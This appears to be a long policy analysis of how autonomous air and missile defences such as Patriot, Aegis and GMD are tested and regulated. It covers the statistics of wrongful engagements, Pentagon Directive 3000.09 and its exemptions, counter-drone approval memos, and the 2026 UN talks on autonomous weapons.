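Against ten missiles, the two assumptions happen to give the same 77 per cent chance of stopping them all. When the defence fails, it usually lets one missile through if faults are independent, but all ten if the fault is shared.

The test record contains likely examples. Kill vehicles failed to separate from their boosters in 2000, 2002 and 2013. A later type failed its first two tests, in January and December 2010. Had a commander fired four of that type in early 2011, the shots would probably have been more likely to fail or succeed together than the formula assumes. Mixing types of interceptor would reduce that tendency. So far GMD has launched more than one interceptor at a target only once, in 2019, when the first hit the warhead and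 the second hit another object, as intended.

### Testing whether a system holds fire

In an intercept test the system is supposed to fire, so there is little opportunity for a wrongful engagement. But a hostile target can still be mistaken for a friendly one. The agency blames operator error for two of Aegis's 11 failures. In one, in June 2017, the interceptor turned away from its target, and press reports at the time said a sailor had mistakenly labelled the target as friendly.

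Showing that a system rarely fires at harmless aircraft takes far more encounters than showing that it often hits missiles. If the true rate of wrongful engagements is r, the chance of getting through n independent encounters without one is (1 − r)^n. To be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below r, testers need enough clean encounters to bring that chance down to 5 per cent:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − r) ≈ 3/r

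For a rate of 1 in 10,000, that means about 30,000 encounters without a wrongful engagement, or about 47,000 if there is one. Demonstrating the rate Patriot needed in 2003, about 1 in 800,000, would take 2.4 million encounters without a wrongful engagement.

None of these encounters requires a live missile. An Aegis crew with the firing key at red can already see which passing aircraft the computer would have fired at. A radar that detects 1,000 flights a day could log 30,000 in a month, and militaries should collect such records because they are cheap to gather. But nearly all of those flights would be airliners on published routes with working transponders. The dangerous cases are unlucky combinations of circumstances like the Tornado's, and a month of airport traffic may contain none. Flying the same awkward approach 30,000 times would not help either, since the system will probably respond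 in much the same way each time.

DOT&E's descriptions of the 22 events in fiscal 2025 mention no friendly or civilian aircraft. This omission is partly reasonable, because most of the tests concerned ballistic missiles, which are very different from airliners. It is more of a concern for Patriot and Aegis, which also shoot at aircraft. Most evidence about rare wartime mistakes therefore has to come from simulation.

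### Whether the simulations deserve belief

A simulation goes through three checks. Verification checks whether the program does what its designers specified. Validation compares the program's results with the real world. Accreditation is an official's decision to accept the simulation for a particular purpose, so a model of an interceptor's flight may be accredited for predicting hits but not for predicting mistaken identity.

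DOT&E reports that independent accreditation of models has sped up but large gaps remain. The joint tests have no accredited model of Patriot, the system with the worst record of firing at friendly aircraft, and nobody has validated the models of the debris that follows an intercept. The agency's models of enemy missiles also lag behind the real missiles, a problem DOT&E has reported since fiscal 2021. The American Physical Society, citing a 2018 GAO review, says the simulations routinely used optimistic models of GMD's performance.

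The Missile Defense Agency (MDA) was building a digital simulation of the entire defence, from first detection to intercept, but withdrew the funding in fiscal 2024. *DOT&E warns of key missile defense assessment gap as MDA pulls funding* (Sherman, 2025) reported alarm at the test office, DOT&E. The simulation was still unfunded in fiscal 2025, and DOT&E now says that nobody can fully assess the defence's effectiveness without such a tool.

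Simulation and flight testing also depend on each other. The agency says that its flight tests provide data to "anchor" its models. If those flights involve single, well-lit targets with simple decoys, the models are anchored only near those conditions, and analysts have to extrapolate to a night raid by ten missiles. Running the simulation many times reduces the random error in its results but does not correct a wrong assumption.

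Estimates of wrongful engagements may depend most on assumptions that have little to do with missiles, such as how often transponders fail. In the invented Patriot example, one friendly flight in 10,000 had a silent transponder and also flew like a missile. If the system fires at half of those, it fires at 1 friendly flight in 20,000. A simulation in which transponders fail a tenth as often would give 1 in 200,000, even with a perfect model of the radar and the software. Someone has to measure the real failure rate by counting broken transponders at airfields.

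### Testing the connections

With networks such as the Army's IBCS, testers have to check the connections between systems as well as the systems themselves. Six systems have 15 possible pairings and twelve have 66, and any pairing can have a fault even when every system passes its own tests. On the Gettysburg, for example, IFF replies did not match up properly with the shared tracks.

Software problems in a 2016 user test of IBCS helped to delay the Army's production decision by several years. Soldiers repeated the test in 2020, and the Army approved full-rate production in 2023 after a further operational test. DOT&E's 2025 review of the wider missile-defence system mentions IBCS only as the network that the Army's new radar connects to. But it lists interoperability and coordinating engagements among its five main challenges, the same five that DOT&E named a year earlier.

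Collins says that software linking IBCS, the Navy's Cooperative Engagement Capability and an Air Force command centre is on course to reach the services in 2027–2028. Later versions should combine identification evidence from all their sensors. Such combined evidence could have saved the F/A-18 in 2003, if another unit's radar had shown an aircraft where Patriot reported a missile. It could also spread one radar's mistake to every battery on the network. Testing each service's equipment separately would reveal neither effect.

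A good network test would therefore include deliberate faults. Testers could give one radar a false track, or hide a friendly aircraft's IFF reply from one ship, and see whether the error spreads to the rest of the network. DOT&E wants similar tests for cyber-attacks, with several systems and real crews, and says the agency has struggled to hold them at full scale.

### A smaller test office

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E to cut its staff by about half, to 46, and to end its contractor support. He said an internal review had found redundant work, and he expected to save more than $300 million a year. The office still reports to Congress. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) came out in March, signed by an official performing the director's duties.

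The office's marks beside each missile-defence event show that it observed three of the 14 that began before June 2025, including the live intercept from Guam. It observed two of the eight from June onwards, both computer simulations. The share hardly changed, but there were too few events to show what effect the cuts had. The office was already absent from most events before the cuts, so it had little coverage to lose.

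Independent oversight had made a difference shortly before. In December 2024 DOT&E rejected the agency's test plan because it did not provide enough resources for future flight tests. The agency has since received the money to replace one test ship and part of the money for another, which addresses one of the main objections. A small office can still reject a plan, but it takes more people to check whether a simulation deserves accreditation, and the evidence about wrongful engagements has to come from simulations.

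The testing workload is also rising. Collins plans tests at least every quarter, and the agency must test Golden Dome too, which has a target of summer 2028, according to the Senate Armed Services Committee's *To Receive Testimony on the Department of Defense Missile Defense Activities* (2026). Edwards (2025) explains in *Pentagon Unveils Policy on Missile Defense Tech Acquisition* that a directive on buying missile defences lets some software-intensive elements leave the acquisition process before the production decision. The directive requires an independent technical risk assessment before that decision, so elements that leave early presumably skip it. Leaving early suits a planning tool better than it suits software that labels tracks.

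### What learned software adds

Collins told Congress that his agency is embedding machine learning across its network to make better use of weapons, particularly against large raids. He did not say that it would identify aircraft, but classifying tracks is an obvious use. Engineers train a classifier on many labelled examples instead of writing a rule, and the software adjusts thousands or millions of internal numbers until its labels match those in the examples. The classifier may well make fewer mistakes than a hand-written rule, and testers can run it on a huge library of recorded tracks overnight, but it contains no if-then statement that a ship's doctrine board could read and debate.

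A classifier may also encounter objects unlike anything in its training data. Many classifiers must assign every object to a category they know, so they may label a new kind of drone a "cruise missile" or "bird" with high confidence. A small share of unfamiliar tracks can cause most of the errors. For example, a hypothetical classifier might mislabel 0.1 per cent of familiar tracks and 30 per cent of unfamiliar ones. If 1 per cent of wartime tracks are unfamiliar, its overall error rate is about 0.4 per cent, and three-quarters of the errors come from the unfamiliar tracks. Testers can check for this weakness by leaving whole types of aircraft out of the training data and seeing how the classifier labels them.

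Software updates are a second difficulty. Over about a year, the agency used lessons from the Red Sea and Israel to send 15 rapid updates to Aegis ships whose software had already been certified. DOT&E says similar updates to THAAD should have operational testing. With conventional code, engineers can often trace which functions a change affects and retest those. Retraining a classifier can shift all its internal numbers, so fixing its errors on drones may create new ones on helicopters. If each of 15 updates needed 30,000 new encounters, testers would have to run 450,000 a year, almost certainly in simulation. Rerunning every past mistake after each update takes much less work and is worth doing, but it will catch only mistakes that somebody has already seen.

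Deliberate deception undermines the statistics more seriously. The figure of 30,000 holds only if encounters in war resemble a random sample of those in the test. An enemy will look for cases the system gets wrong and can exploit the same one repeatedly, either to get a missile through or to provoke fire at a harmless aircraft. Researchers have known since 2013 that changes to a picture too small for a person to notice can make an image classifier mislabel it. Hand-written rules can be fooled too, and commanders worry about copied IFF codes, but their authors can at least list the conditions an enemy would have to imitate. For a learned classifier, the best substitute is a team of testers who try to fool it, but if they fail, an enemy may still find a way they missed.

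The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires realistic testing, and new testing after changes, but it cannot supply the encounters missing from the tests. Designers can make the system depend less on those encounters by setting fixed limits on speed, area and course, and blocking automatic fire at any track outside them, even if the classifier labels it a threat with high confidence. A mislabelled airliner would then be safe from automatic fire as long as it stayed outside those limits.

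## The Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons and its exemption for defence

In the United States, Directive 3000.09 sets the rules for deciding whether a weapon with autonomous functions may enter service. For an air defence, that decision has to be made even though tests cannot measure the system's rarest mistakes. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) was the original directive, and the current version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), took effect on 25 January 2023. Michael Horowitz, who directed the Pentagon's Emerging Capabilities Policy Office, called the rewrite "not a major policy change", according to Breaking Defense. That is fair for most of the text, but the rewrite also widened an exemption that matters a great deal for missile defence.

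### How the directive sorts weapons

The directive classifies weapons by what they can do once activated. An autonomous weapon system can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system can do the same, but an operator can end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. A semi-autonomous weapon system may engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

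Supervised weapons are therefore a type of autonomous weapon. A weapon that also has a semi-autonomous setting is still classified as autonomous. Aegis, with its Auto-Special setting, and Patriot, with its automatic mode, both count as autonomous even if their crews approve every shot for years.

The semi-autonomous category is broad too. Software may find, track, identify and rank the targets and choose the moment to fire, as long as the operator decides what to attack. The category also includes missiles that find their target after launch, if the crew's procedures make it likely that the seeker will see only the chosen target. This can go wrong, as it did in 2003, when an interceptor killed Lieutenant White because its seeker found his F/A-18 instead of a ballistic missile.

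A "specific target group" can be a particular flight of enemy aircraft but not a model of aircraft. An operator who approves the twelve tracks on the screen is using a semi-autonomous weapon, while one who approves "any cruise missile in this sector" is using an autonomous one. Just Security points out that the definition becomes vague when the group changes, as when a tank formation scatters before the drones sent to attack it arrive. The same problem arises in air defence if three more tracks join the twelve after the operator has approved them. The directive does not make clear whether the approval covers the new tracks, one of which might be a returning friendly jet.

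### Human judgment without a human in the loop

Every weapon under the directive must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The glossary does not define the phrase. According to Just Security, the US mission to the United Nations said in 2016 that the phrase was deliberately vague because the right level depends on the weapon and the situation.

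Neither version requires a person to approve each engagement. Such a rule would make the approval process for autonomous weapons pointless, since no autonomous weapon could pass it. Horowitz also told reporters that the directive does not prohibit any particular weapon. Yet a former official whose office rewrote the text recalls in War on the Rocks that many people inside the Pentagon mistakenly believed the 2012 version banned autonomous weapons, while campaigners outside seemed to think the Pentagon was stockpiling them.

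A flexible standard has an advantage for missile defence because it can include judgment exercised before an engagement. A captain who spends weeks choosing Aegis doctrine statements may exercise more judgment than an operator who has three seconds to press a button. But the standard could also cover the Patriot crews of 2003, who had authority over the shot but little basis for questioning the system's classification of the target. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the new directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks.

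The requirements for displays and controls are more concrete. The 2023 text adds that displays and controls should clearly show which actions the operator must take and which the system will take by itself. This information would have been useful to the Patriot director who ordered launchers to "ready" while the batteries were in automatic mode. Both versions also require feedback on the system's status, which the Gettysburg's crew needed when their identification equipment was failing.

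### Limits, tests and two senior reviews

The 2012 version required a weapon to complete its engagements within the time the commander and operator intended. The 2023 version adds a geographic area and other relevant constraints. A weapon that cannot stay within these limits must end the engagement or get more input from an operator before continuing. The directive gives no figures in seconds or kilometres. The lack of figures hardly matters for a gun that fires for a few seconds, but it matters more for an interceptor drone that can keep flying after its target has gone.

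Testers must use realistic conditions, allow for an enemy who adapts, and look for unanticipated behaviour. They must also confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram any AI in the weapon. After a change, they must test again to check that critical safety features still work. The 2012 text required testing of every new operating state (roughly, every new condition the system can be in). The 2023 text makes that testing subject to the direction of DOT&E, the Pentagon's independent test office.

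The directive requires "sufficient confidence" and sets no maximum rate of wrongful engagements. It makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing research priorities that include minimum thresholds of risk and reliability. The glossary adds that minimising failures does not mean never engaging targets.

An autonomous weapon outside the exemptions needs senior approval before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it at both stages. The under secretary for research and engineering must also approve development, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment must also approve fielding. A working group that includes lawyers and testers supports these officials.

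The 2023 text adds several items to the reviewers' list. The most relevant to air defence requires them to verify, before development, that the weapon's targeting logic and planned use account for risks to "non-targets". The Tornado, the F/A-18 and the Iranian airliner were all non-targets that air defences shot down. Exempt defences must still meet the directive's general requirements, but the three officials do not have to review how they account for this risk.

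### What paragraph 1.2.d exempts

Paragraph 1.2.d of the 2023 text lists the exemptions. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt if they have no mode in which they are intended to work autonomously. The exemption for supervised defences has changed since 2012, and the 2023 text adds an exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles and vessels.

| Subject | 2012 wording | 2023 wording |
| --- | --- | --- |
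| Permitted targets of supervised defences | Anything except humans | Materiel targets |
| Attacks that justify the exemption | Time-critical or saturation attacks | The same |
| Installations | Static defence of manned installations | Static defence of installations with personnel, including networked defence by a weapon located elsewhere |
| Ships, vehicles and aircraft with people aboard | Onboard defence | Onboard defence, networked defence or both |
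| Remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels | No such exemption | Supervised defence against materiel targets |
| Non-lethal, non-kinetic force | Exempt against materiel targets | The same |

An exempt weapon skips only the two senior reviews. It still has to meet the directive's requirements on human judgment, testing, training and legal review, and go through the ordinary procedures for buying weapons. The Department of Defense wants its acquisition rules to require a written record of why a weapon is exempt, but the directive does not require that record to be published. The working group gives advice on whether a weapon needs review only if the service or agency concerned asks for it. A programme office with a deadline could therefore probably interpret the exemption broadly without any outsider finding out.

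Commanders also may not use or modify a weapon in a way that takes it outside the exemption unless the senior officials approve. Modifications to older weapons such as Aegis, Patriot and Phalanx, which entered service decades before the directive, need senior review unless the weapon's intended use is exempt. Replacing hand-written rules with a learned classifier could avoid this review, because paragraph 1.2.d depends on how people will use the weapon, not on how its software works.

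The networked wording is the most important change. In an onboard defence, the weapon is in the same place as the people it protects, and the crew usually have a good idea of what is nearby. In a networked defence, the launcher may be far from the people it protects, and its crew may rely on another unit's track. Defending a base this way has advantages, including the extra warning that a distant or airborne radar provides. However, one unit's mistaken track can lead another unit to fire, and the launcher's crew may have no independent way to check it.

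The word "local" still limits the exemption, but the glossary does not define it. The flow chart that helps officials decide whether a weapon needs review omits the word and does not define "time-critical".

The exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles is in one respect wider than the one for defending people, because it does not require a local defence or a time-critical or saturation attack. On a literal reading, a supervised weapon protecting a robot boat could be exempt from senior review in circumstances where the same weapon protecting a crewed ship would not be. This may be loose drafting, since protecting an uncrewed boat seems a weaker reason to risk misidentifying a target.

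The exemption for non-lethal, non-kinetic force does not require supervision. The 2012 text gives some forms of electronic attack as an example. A jammer that breaks a drone's radio link could therefore choose its targets unsupervised and still skip senior review. Jamming usually does less harm than a missile, although a jammed drone may cause damage where it comes down and the interference may affect other users of the radio spectrum.

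### A gun, a battery and a national network

Phalanx fits the exemption almost perfectly when it fires at an anti-ship missile. The crew supervise it, the target is a machine, the attack leaves only seconds to respond, and the gun is on the ship it protects. It fits less well when the target is a helicopter or a small boat with people aboard.

That difficulty is greater for a missile battery that may meet crewed aircraft. The directive refers readers to the Pentagon's military dictionary for the meaning of "materiel", which ordinarily means military equipment. A fighter is military equipment, so a lawyer could argue that a weapon that automatically engages fighters is exempt. Another could reply that everybody knows the shot will probably kill the pilot. The 2012 wording had much the same gap, since selecting an aircraft is arguably different from selecting the human inside it. The 2023 text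 does not resolve the question, but a future revision could do so with one sentence about crewed aircraft.

Even that sentence would not have protected the Tornado, because the battery's crew believed they were defending it against an anti-radiation missile, which is a materiel target in a time-critical attack. The exemption depends on the targets a weapon is intended to engage, but an unintended engagement is by definition an attack on something else. A battery that is supposed to shoot only at missiles can therefore qualify even though its main danger to friendly forces is that it mistakes aircraft for missiles.

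A nationwide network is even harder to fit into the directive's text. It can stay exempt at any size if an operator must select every target and nobody intends it to have an autonomous mode. If it does have such a mode, its supporters would have to call it a local defence of installations or of platforms with people aboard. That would be difficult to argue, because a city is not an installation in the usual military sense and a network that covers a continent is not local.

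They could instead describe the network as many local defences joined together, each exempt on its own. Golden Dome, the planned American shield, is the obvious candidate for this argument. A defended circle 100 km in radius covers about 31,400 square kilometres, so about 260 of them would equal the area of the 48 contiguous states. The 2023 wording about networked defence makes this reading easier to justify than it was in 2012. But it would be a poor reason to skip senior review, because the network could spread a false track in a way that no single battery could.

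### An update that was due in September

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026). It ordered the Secretary of War, the administration's title for the defence secretary, to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. The Pentagon had apparently not published a revised text by early December, so the 2023 version remains the latest public one.

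The memorandum does not say which paragraphs should change. It tells agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment and to ensure that AI systems are reliable, robust and controllable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action when needed. A human on the loop could satisfy that definition, so the memorandum gives no reason to expect a new rule requiring consent for each shot. It also ordered a classified annex within the same 90 days, which could contain some of the detail that matters most to air defence.

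A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, wrote to Hegseth. Gallego (2026) worried that a rapid update could weaken reviews and lead to friendly fire or civilian deaths. He asked six questions and wanted answers by 26 June:

- How will the new directive prevent friendly fire against American troops?
- Has the Pentagon assessed whether adversaries want to use autonomous-weapon incidents to cost the United States its bases and overflight rights abroad?
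- How is it balancing rapid adoption against the danger that an enemy will manipulate a weapon into harming friends or civilians?
- What safeguards protect civilians in host countries?
- Have allies received briefings on autonomous weapons in their territory, and how often?
- Who is responsible for limiting civilian harm, and does the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group have staff for it?

The questions about manipulation matter especially for missile defence. If an enemy tricked an American battery into shooting down an airliner in an allied country, the United States could lose its base there, and that loss might be worth more to the enemy than a successful missile strike.

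### The Senate's draft rules

Congress may put some of this into law. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the 2027 defence bill on 10 June. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) traces most of the autonomy provisions to a bill by two Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed. The committee's Republican majority accepted them. The draft also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

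The provisions keep the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but explain it in more detail. Operators must be able to supervise a system, receive adequate monitoring data, end an engagement and take manual control. The system must also keep records of the data and logic behind its target selection. These requirements are compatible with a human on the loop. The draft would write the existing senior review into law, so a defence secretary could not abolish it by memo. If the draft copies the present process closely, it will presumably preserve the exemption for local defence.

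Its most useful provision for air defence may be a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Shootdowns are too rare to give a precise estimate of risk. If a force records two in a war, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the expected number in a similar war runs from about 0.2 to 7.2, a thirtyfold range. If it also records 40 near misses, the interval for those is about 29 to 54, less than a twofold range. That is precise enough to show whether a software update has doubled the danger, provided that crews report near misses consistently. The committee assigned DOT&E to check that systems work in realistic conditions, although the Pentagon's budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds.

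The provisions had not become law by early December. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) says an attempt to bring the Senate bill to the floor failed on 14 July, with 50 votes in favour and 46 against, and that the House passed its own version by 216 to 212 eight days later. Committee staff then began negotiating a compromise. Richman's *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA* (2026) says the Senate majority leader, John Thune, started the procedure on 3 December for a larger package that might include the defence bill, and said its text might appear that weekend. The main public dispute was over money for the war with Iran, and there was no public indication of whether the autonomy rules had survived.

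If Congress does not pass a final bill by 3 January 2027, both versions expire. That would delay the autonomy rules but probably not end them. Democrats won both chambers in November, and Reed is in line to chair the committee that would write the Senate's next version.

### Faster approval for weapons against drones

While the directive's update was late, Hegseth changed a different set of approvals. His memo of 28 September told the military to treat delays in approving counter-drone equipment as operational risks, according to Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* gives the details:

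- The services may not repeat a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates new risk.
- Lawyers should finish reviewing a counter-drone weapon within ten days of receiving the information they need.
- Officials are to issue interim or conditional approvals when tests suggest that the risk is low or manageable.
- Anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation, which goes to Joint Interagency Task Force 401, the body that coordinates the Pentagon's counter-drone work.

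The memo does not change the rules for operating counter-drone systems, so it gives crews no new permission to fire. But it speeds up safety and legal reviews, which are among the main checks left for the many counter-drone weapons that can skip the senior review. These include weapons that require an operator to choose the target, supervised local defences, and systems that only jam.

Some of the changes are reasonable. If the Army has tested a radar-guided gun, the Navy learns little by repeating identical paperwork. The definition of "the same use" matters more, because a gun that is safe at a remote desert outpost could be dangerous beside an airport, even with the same software and targets. Directive 3000.09 requires monitoring for changes in the operating environment that call for new tests, and reviewers should treat a move to a busy airport as such a change.

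The memo also gives officials a reason to worry about being too cautious. Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that a corrected version dated 5 November requires officials to record a delay or denial as a "risk of inaction". It is reasonable to make the risk of waiting visible after drones flew over Langley for 17 nights while nobody had authority to act. But a reviewer who refuses approval must explain the decision to the task force responsible for getting these weapons into use, and the public accounts mention no similar requirement for a reviewer who grants it. The corrected memo also sends finished legal reviews to the Pentagon's general counsel through the task force's own legal adviser, rather than through a deputy general counsel as an earlier version did.

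### Whether command software is a weapon

Directive 3000.09 applies only to weapon systems. That is a problem when software elsewhere chooses the target and the launcher only carries out the command. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande, argues that people still read the directive as if autonomy were a property of the drone or missile. Bondar and Mande want the definition to cover any "agent", including command software, that can select and engage targets without further human intervention.

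Just Security recommends tightening the definitions without an overhaul, and suggests clarifying what counts as a specific target group and how to classify AI that plans or advises on attacks. It also recognises that autonomy may come to lie mainly in a network of connected platforms, which would make definitions that focus on the individual weapon harder to apply. The two articles agree about the gap and differ mostly over how much to rewrite.

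Missile defence is a strong example for Bondar and Mande because its battle management software can choose targets for launchers many kilometres away. The existing definition can cover the sensors, software and launcher if officials treat them as one weapon system. But the 2023 exemption refers to a weapon that is not in the same place as the installation it protects. This suggests that its drafters were thinking of a launcher, because software running on several computers has no single location.

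The CSIS proposal goes too far in including any military agent whose actions "can lead to a kill or to destruction". A program that schedules ammunition deliveries could meet that description. A narrower test would be whether the software's output causes a weapon to fire unless somebody stops it. That would cover an automatic battle manager but not a planning tool whose advice an officer can ignore.

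A new definition would make clear that the directive's testing and judgment requirements apply to missile-defence software. A supervised network for local defence would still be exempt from senior review unless officials also changed paragraph 1.2.d.

### How long a review is worth

The case for speed is easy to see at a base under attack. Hegseth said that "the pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it" when he announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. Bondar and Mande add that Russia fields fully autonomous weapons in Ukraine and learns from each engagement, so the United States cannot keep up if it deliberates indefinitely.

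The argument for reviewing defensive weapons is that a fault can reach every unit that has the weapon before anyone notices. Tests of the Patriot before 2003 had exposed the misclassification problem, but the Army sent the system to war without fixing it. A review would have helped only if the reviewers had looked at those results and had the power to require a fix.

Suppose a new counter-drone weapon has a 5 per cent chance of a hidden fault that would eventually cause $100 million of harm. A three-month review would always find the fault, and a ten-day review would find it half the time. The expected benefit is $5 million for the long review and $2.5 million for the short one, minus the harm that drones do while the base waits during each review.

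| Harm from drones per month of delay | Net benefit of a three-month review | Net benefit of a ten-day review |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $1 million, a base under attack | $2.0 million | $2.2 million |
| $100,000, a quiet base | $4.7 million | $2.5 million |

The short review is slightly better at the base under attack, while the long one is much better at the quiet base. If a ten-day review found only a tenth of the faults, the long one would be better at both bases. The dispute therefore depends partly on what share of faults a ten-day review finds, which the Pentagon could measure by giving reviewers ten days to examine old cases with known faults.

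Bondar and Mande's proposal conflicts with the directive only in part. They want the military to start experimenting with autonomy in its own exercises. The directive's definition of fielding excludes tests, exercises and experiments, and its first review comes only before formal development, so much of that learning can begin before any senior official gives approval. The deputy defence secretary can also waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The 2012 version did not allow that waiver to remove the legal review. The 2023 version drops this restriction from the waiver paragraph, although other parts of it still require legal reviews.

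## The United Nations talks and the argument over letting software decide to fire

Directive 3000.09 binds only the American armed forces. Since 2017, government experts have been meeting in Geneva to discuss international limits on autonomous weapons. They meet under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. The treaty's 128 parties include all the major military powers and decide by consensus, so a single government can block a new rule.

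Robert in den Bosch, a Dutch ambassador, chaired the expert group from 2024 to 2026. In a 2025 briefing, *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, he listed the inclusion of existing defensive systems among the controversial points in defining an autonomous weapon.

### Limits that an air-defence crew would recognise

The group's task was to agree on "elements of an instrument", provisions that governments might later turn into a treaty or something weaker. Its draft of 18 December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), covers weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening in those tasks. This includes weapons whose target parameters a person set beforehand, so the draft covers Phalanx, Patriot and Aegis when they fire automatically. It allows such weapons under conditions, most of which resemble what air-defence crews already do.

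| Limit in the draft | Nearest air-defence practice | Where the two differ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Types of target | One rule for ballistic missiles, another for aircraft | Software often infers the type from how a track moves |
| Duration | A firing status for a stated period | A base under daily attack may need automatic fire for weeks |
| Geographical scope | Engagement zones; the short reach of Phalanx | Stray rounds and debris can land outside the zone |
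| Number of engagements | Shots at each target; the size of the magazine | Crews limit the shots per target more than the number of targets |
| No significant change to mission parameters without a person | The captain's approval of Aegis doctrine statements | Retraining a classifier can change what the system fires at while the written limits stay the same |
| Timely deactivation or self-destruction | The Aegis firing key; C-RAM shells that burst in the air | Switching off a defence also removes its protection |

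The resemblance probably arises because several governments in the talks operate these defences. The experts' 2023 report had already called for limits on target types, duration and scope, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. A cap on the number of engagements suits air defence least. Ten engagements might be a sensible limit for a drone that hunts tanks, but an air defence battery with the same limit could not fire at an eleventh missile until a person renewed its authority.

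The draft lists limits on target type, duration, area and number of engagements, but omits how much evidence of identity a weapon needs before it fires, the parameter that failed most often in the shootdowns. The Patriot crew who shot down the Tornado mistook it for a permitted target, so they could have followed all of those limits and still fired.

South Africa came closest to filling this gap. Its delegate proposed defining autonomous weapons as those that can "positively identify" a target, according to an automatic transcript of the 31 August session, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Norway's delegate objected that this would exclude weapons that identify targets badly, which are more worrying. Norway was right about the definition, but positive identification would be a good condition for using a weapon.

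The group adopted its final text by consensus on 4 September 2026. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that Russia, the United States and other governments had insisted on weakening it. The final version does not mention predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. Those words would have mattered for learned classifiers, whose mistakes are hard to foresee and trace. The group kept a requirement for control and human judgment, with measures for putting it into practice, according to in den Bosch in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting.

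### Which defences the definition covers

Some governments wanted the definition to exclude existing defences. China's delegate argued that the talks should leave out weapons that have existed for a long time. Norway's delegate said some delegations wanted to omit established weapons such as close-in weapon systems, the family of guns that includes Phalanx. Norway thought including them would do no harm, because they raise no particular concerns about human control.

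Small changes to the definition's wording would have greatly changed how much of air defence it covered. Russia wanted the definition to require "causing death to a person". An interceptor that destroys a missile normally kills nobody, so this wording would have excluded most successful missile defence. Norway replied that nobody could then classify a weapon until after it had fired. The United States, India and Israel preferred the phrase "with lethal force".

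Russia and Israel also disagreed about networks. Russia wanted to cover systems whose sensors, command equipment and weapons are separate units, while Israel worried about including outside sources of information that are not really part of the weapon. Russia's approach suits missile defence better, because in a network like IBCS the mistake that leads to a shot may come from a sensor many kilometres from the launcher.

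Just before the group adopted the text, in den Bosch read out its agreed interpretation, which appears in a United Nations transcript. The definition depends on what a system can do, regardless of its intended purpose, so a defensive purpose does not exempt it. A system meets the definition when the people carrying out the attack have chosen only a class of objects and the system picks among them, but not when they have determined the specific target or a specific group, such as one formation.

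A ship's weapon therefore seems to fall outside the definition when the captain approves fire at one missile, but inside it when the captain authorises fire at any sea-skimming missile. The same weapon could apparently move in and out of the definition as the crew changed the setting, whereas the Pentagon classifies a weapon by its most autonomous mode. Turkey's delegate also put on record that the text allows autonomous functions, including self-protection, within parameters that a person has authorised beforehand, a reading on which automatic missile defence depends.

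### Where the Red Cross draws the line

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of armed conflict, is one of the main advocates of a treaty on autonomous weapons. Its *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) warns that users of such weapons will probably not know who or what the weapon will strike, or when and where. This is only partly true of missile defence, because the commander can't know which missile will come but does know the area and roughly what the target will look like.

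The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) recommends banning autonomous weapons that target people and restricting the rest to objects that are military "by nature", such as missiles, tanks, military radars and warships. A civilian bus that carries soldiers for a day can be a lawful target and then stop being one before the weapon strikes, but a missile does not go back to civilian use. The December draft had restricted autonomous weapons to "military objects", but that limit was gone by the following summer.

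The ICRC's rules would not restrict most missile defence. They would also seem to allow automatic fire at crewed fighters, as at crewed tanks and warships, because a fighter's radar profile describes an aircraft rather than a person. The Pentagon's exemption for "materiel targets" leaves the same gap.

### Two more years of talks

On 29 October 2026, 163 states supported a resolution on autonomous weapons in the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, according to the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots. The ICRC described the resolution as a call to negotiate an instrument. Such resolutions are not binding, and the Geneva talks still required consensus.

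The Review Conference opened there on 16 November. About 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Russia had told the preparatory meeting that existing law was enough and that each state should choose its own form of human control. Ukraine supported a protocol or was at least open to one, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026). In August, Ukraine's delegate had urged the experts to consider how armies would realistically use such weapons, and warned that rules would work only if states were ready to accept them.

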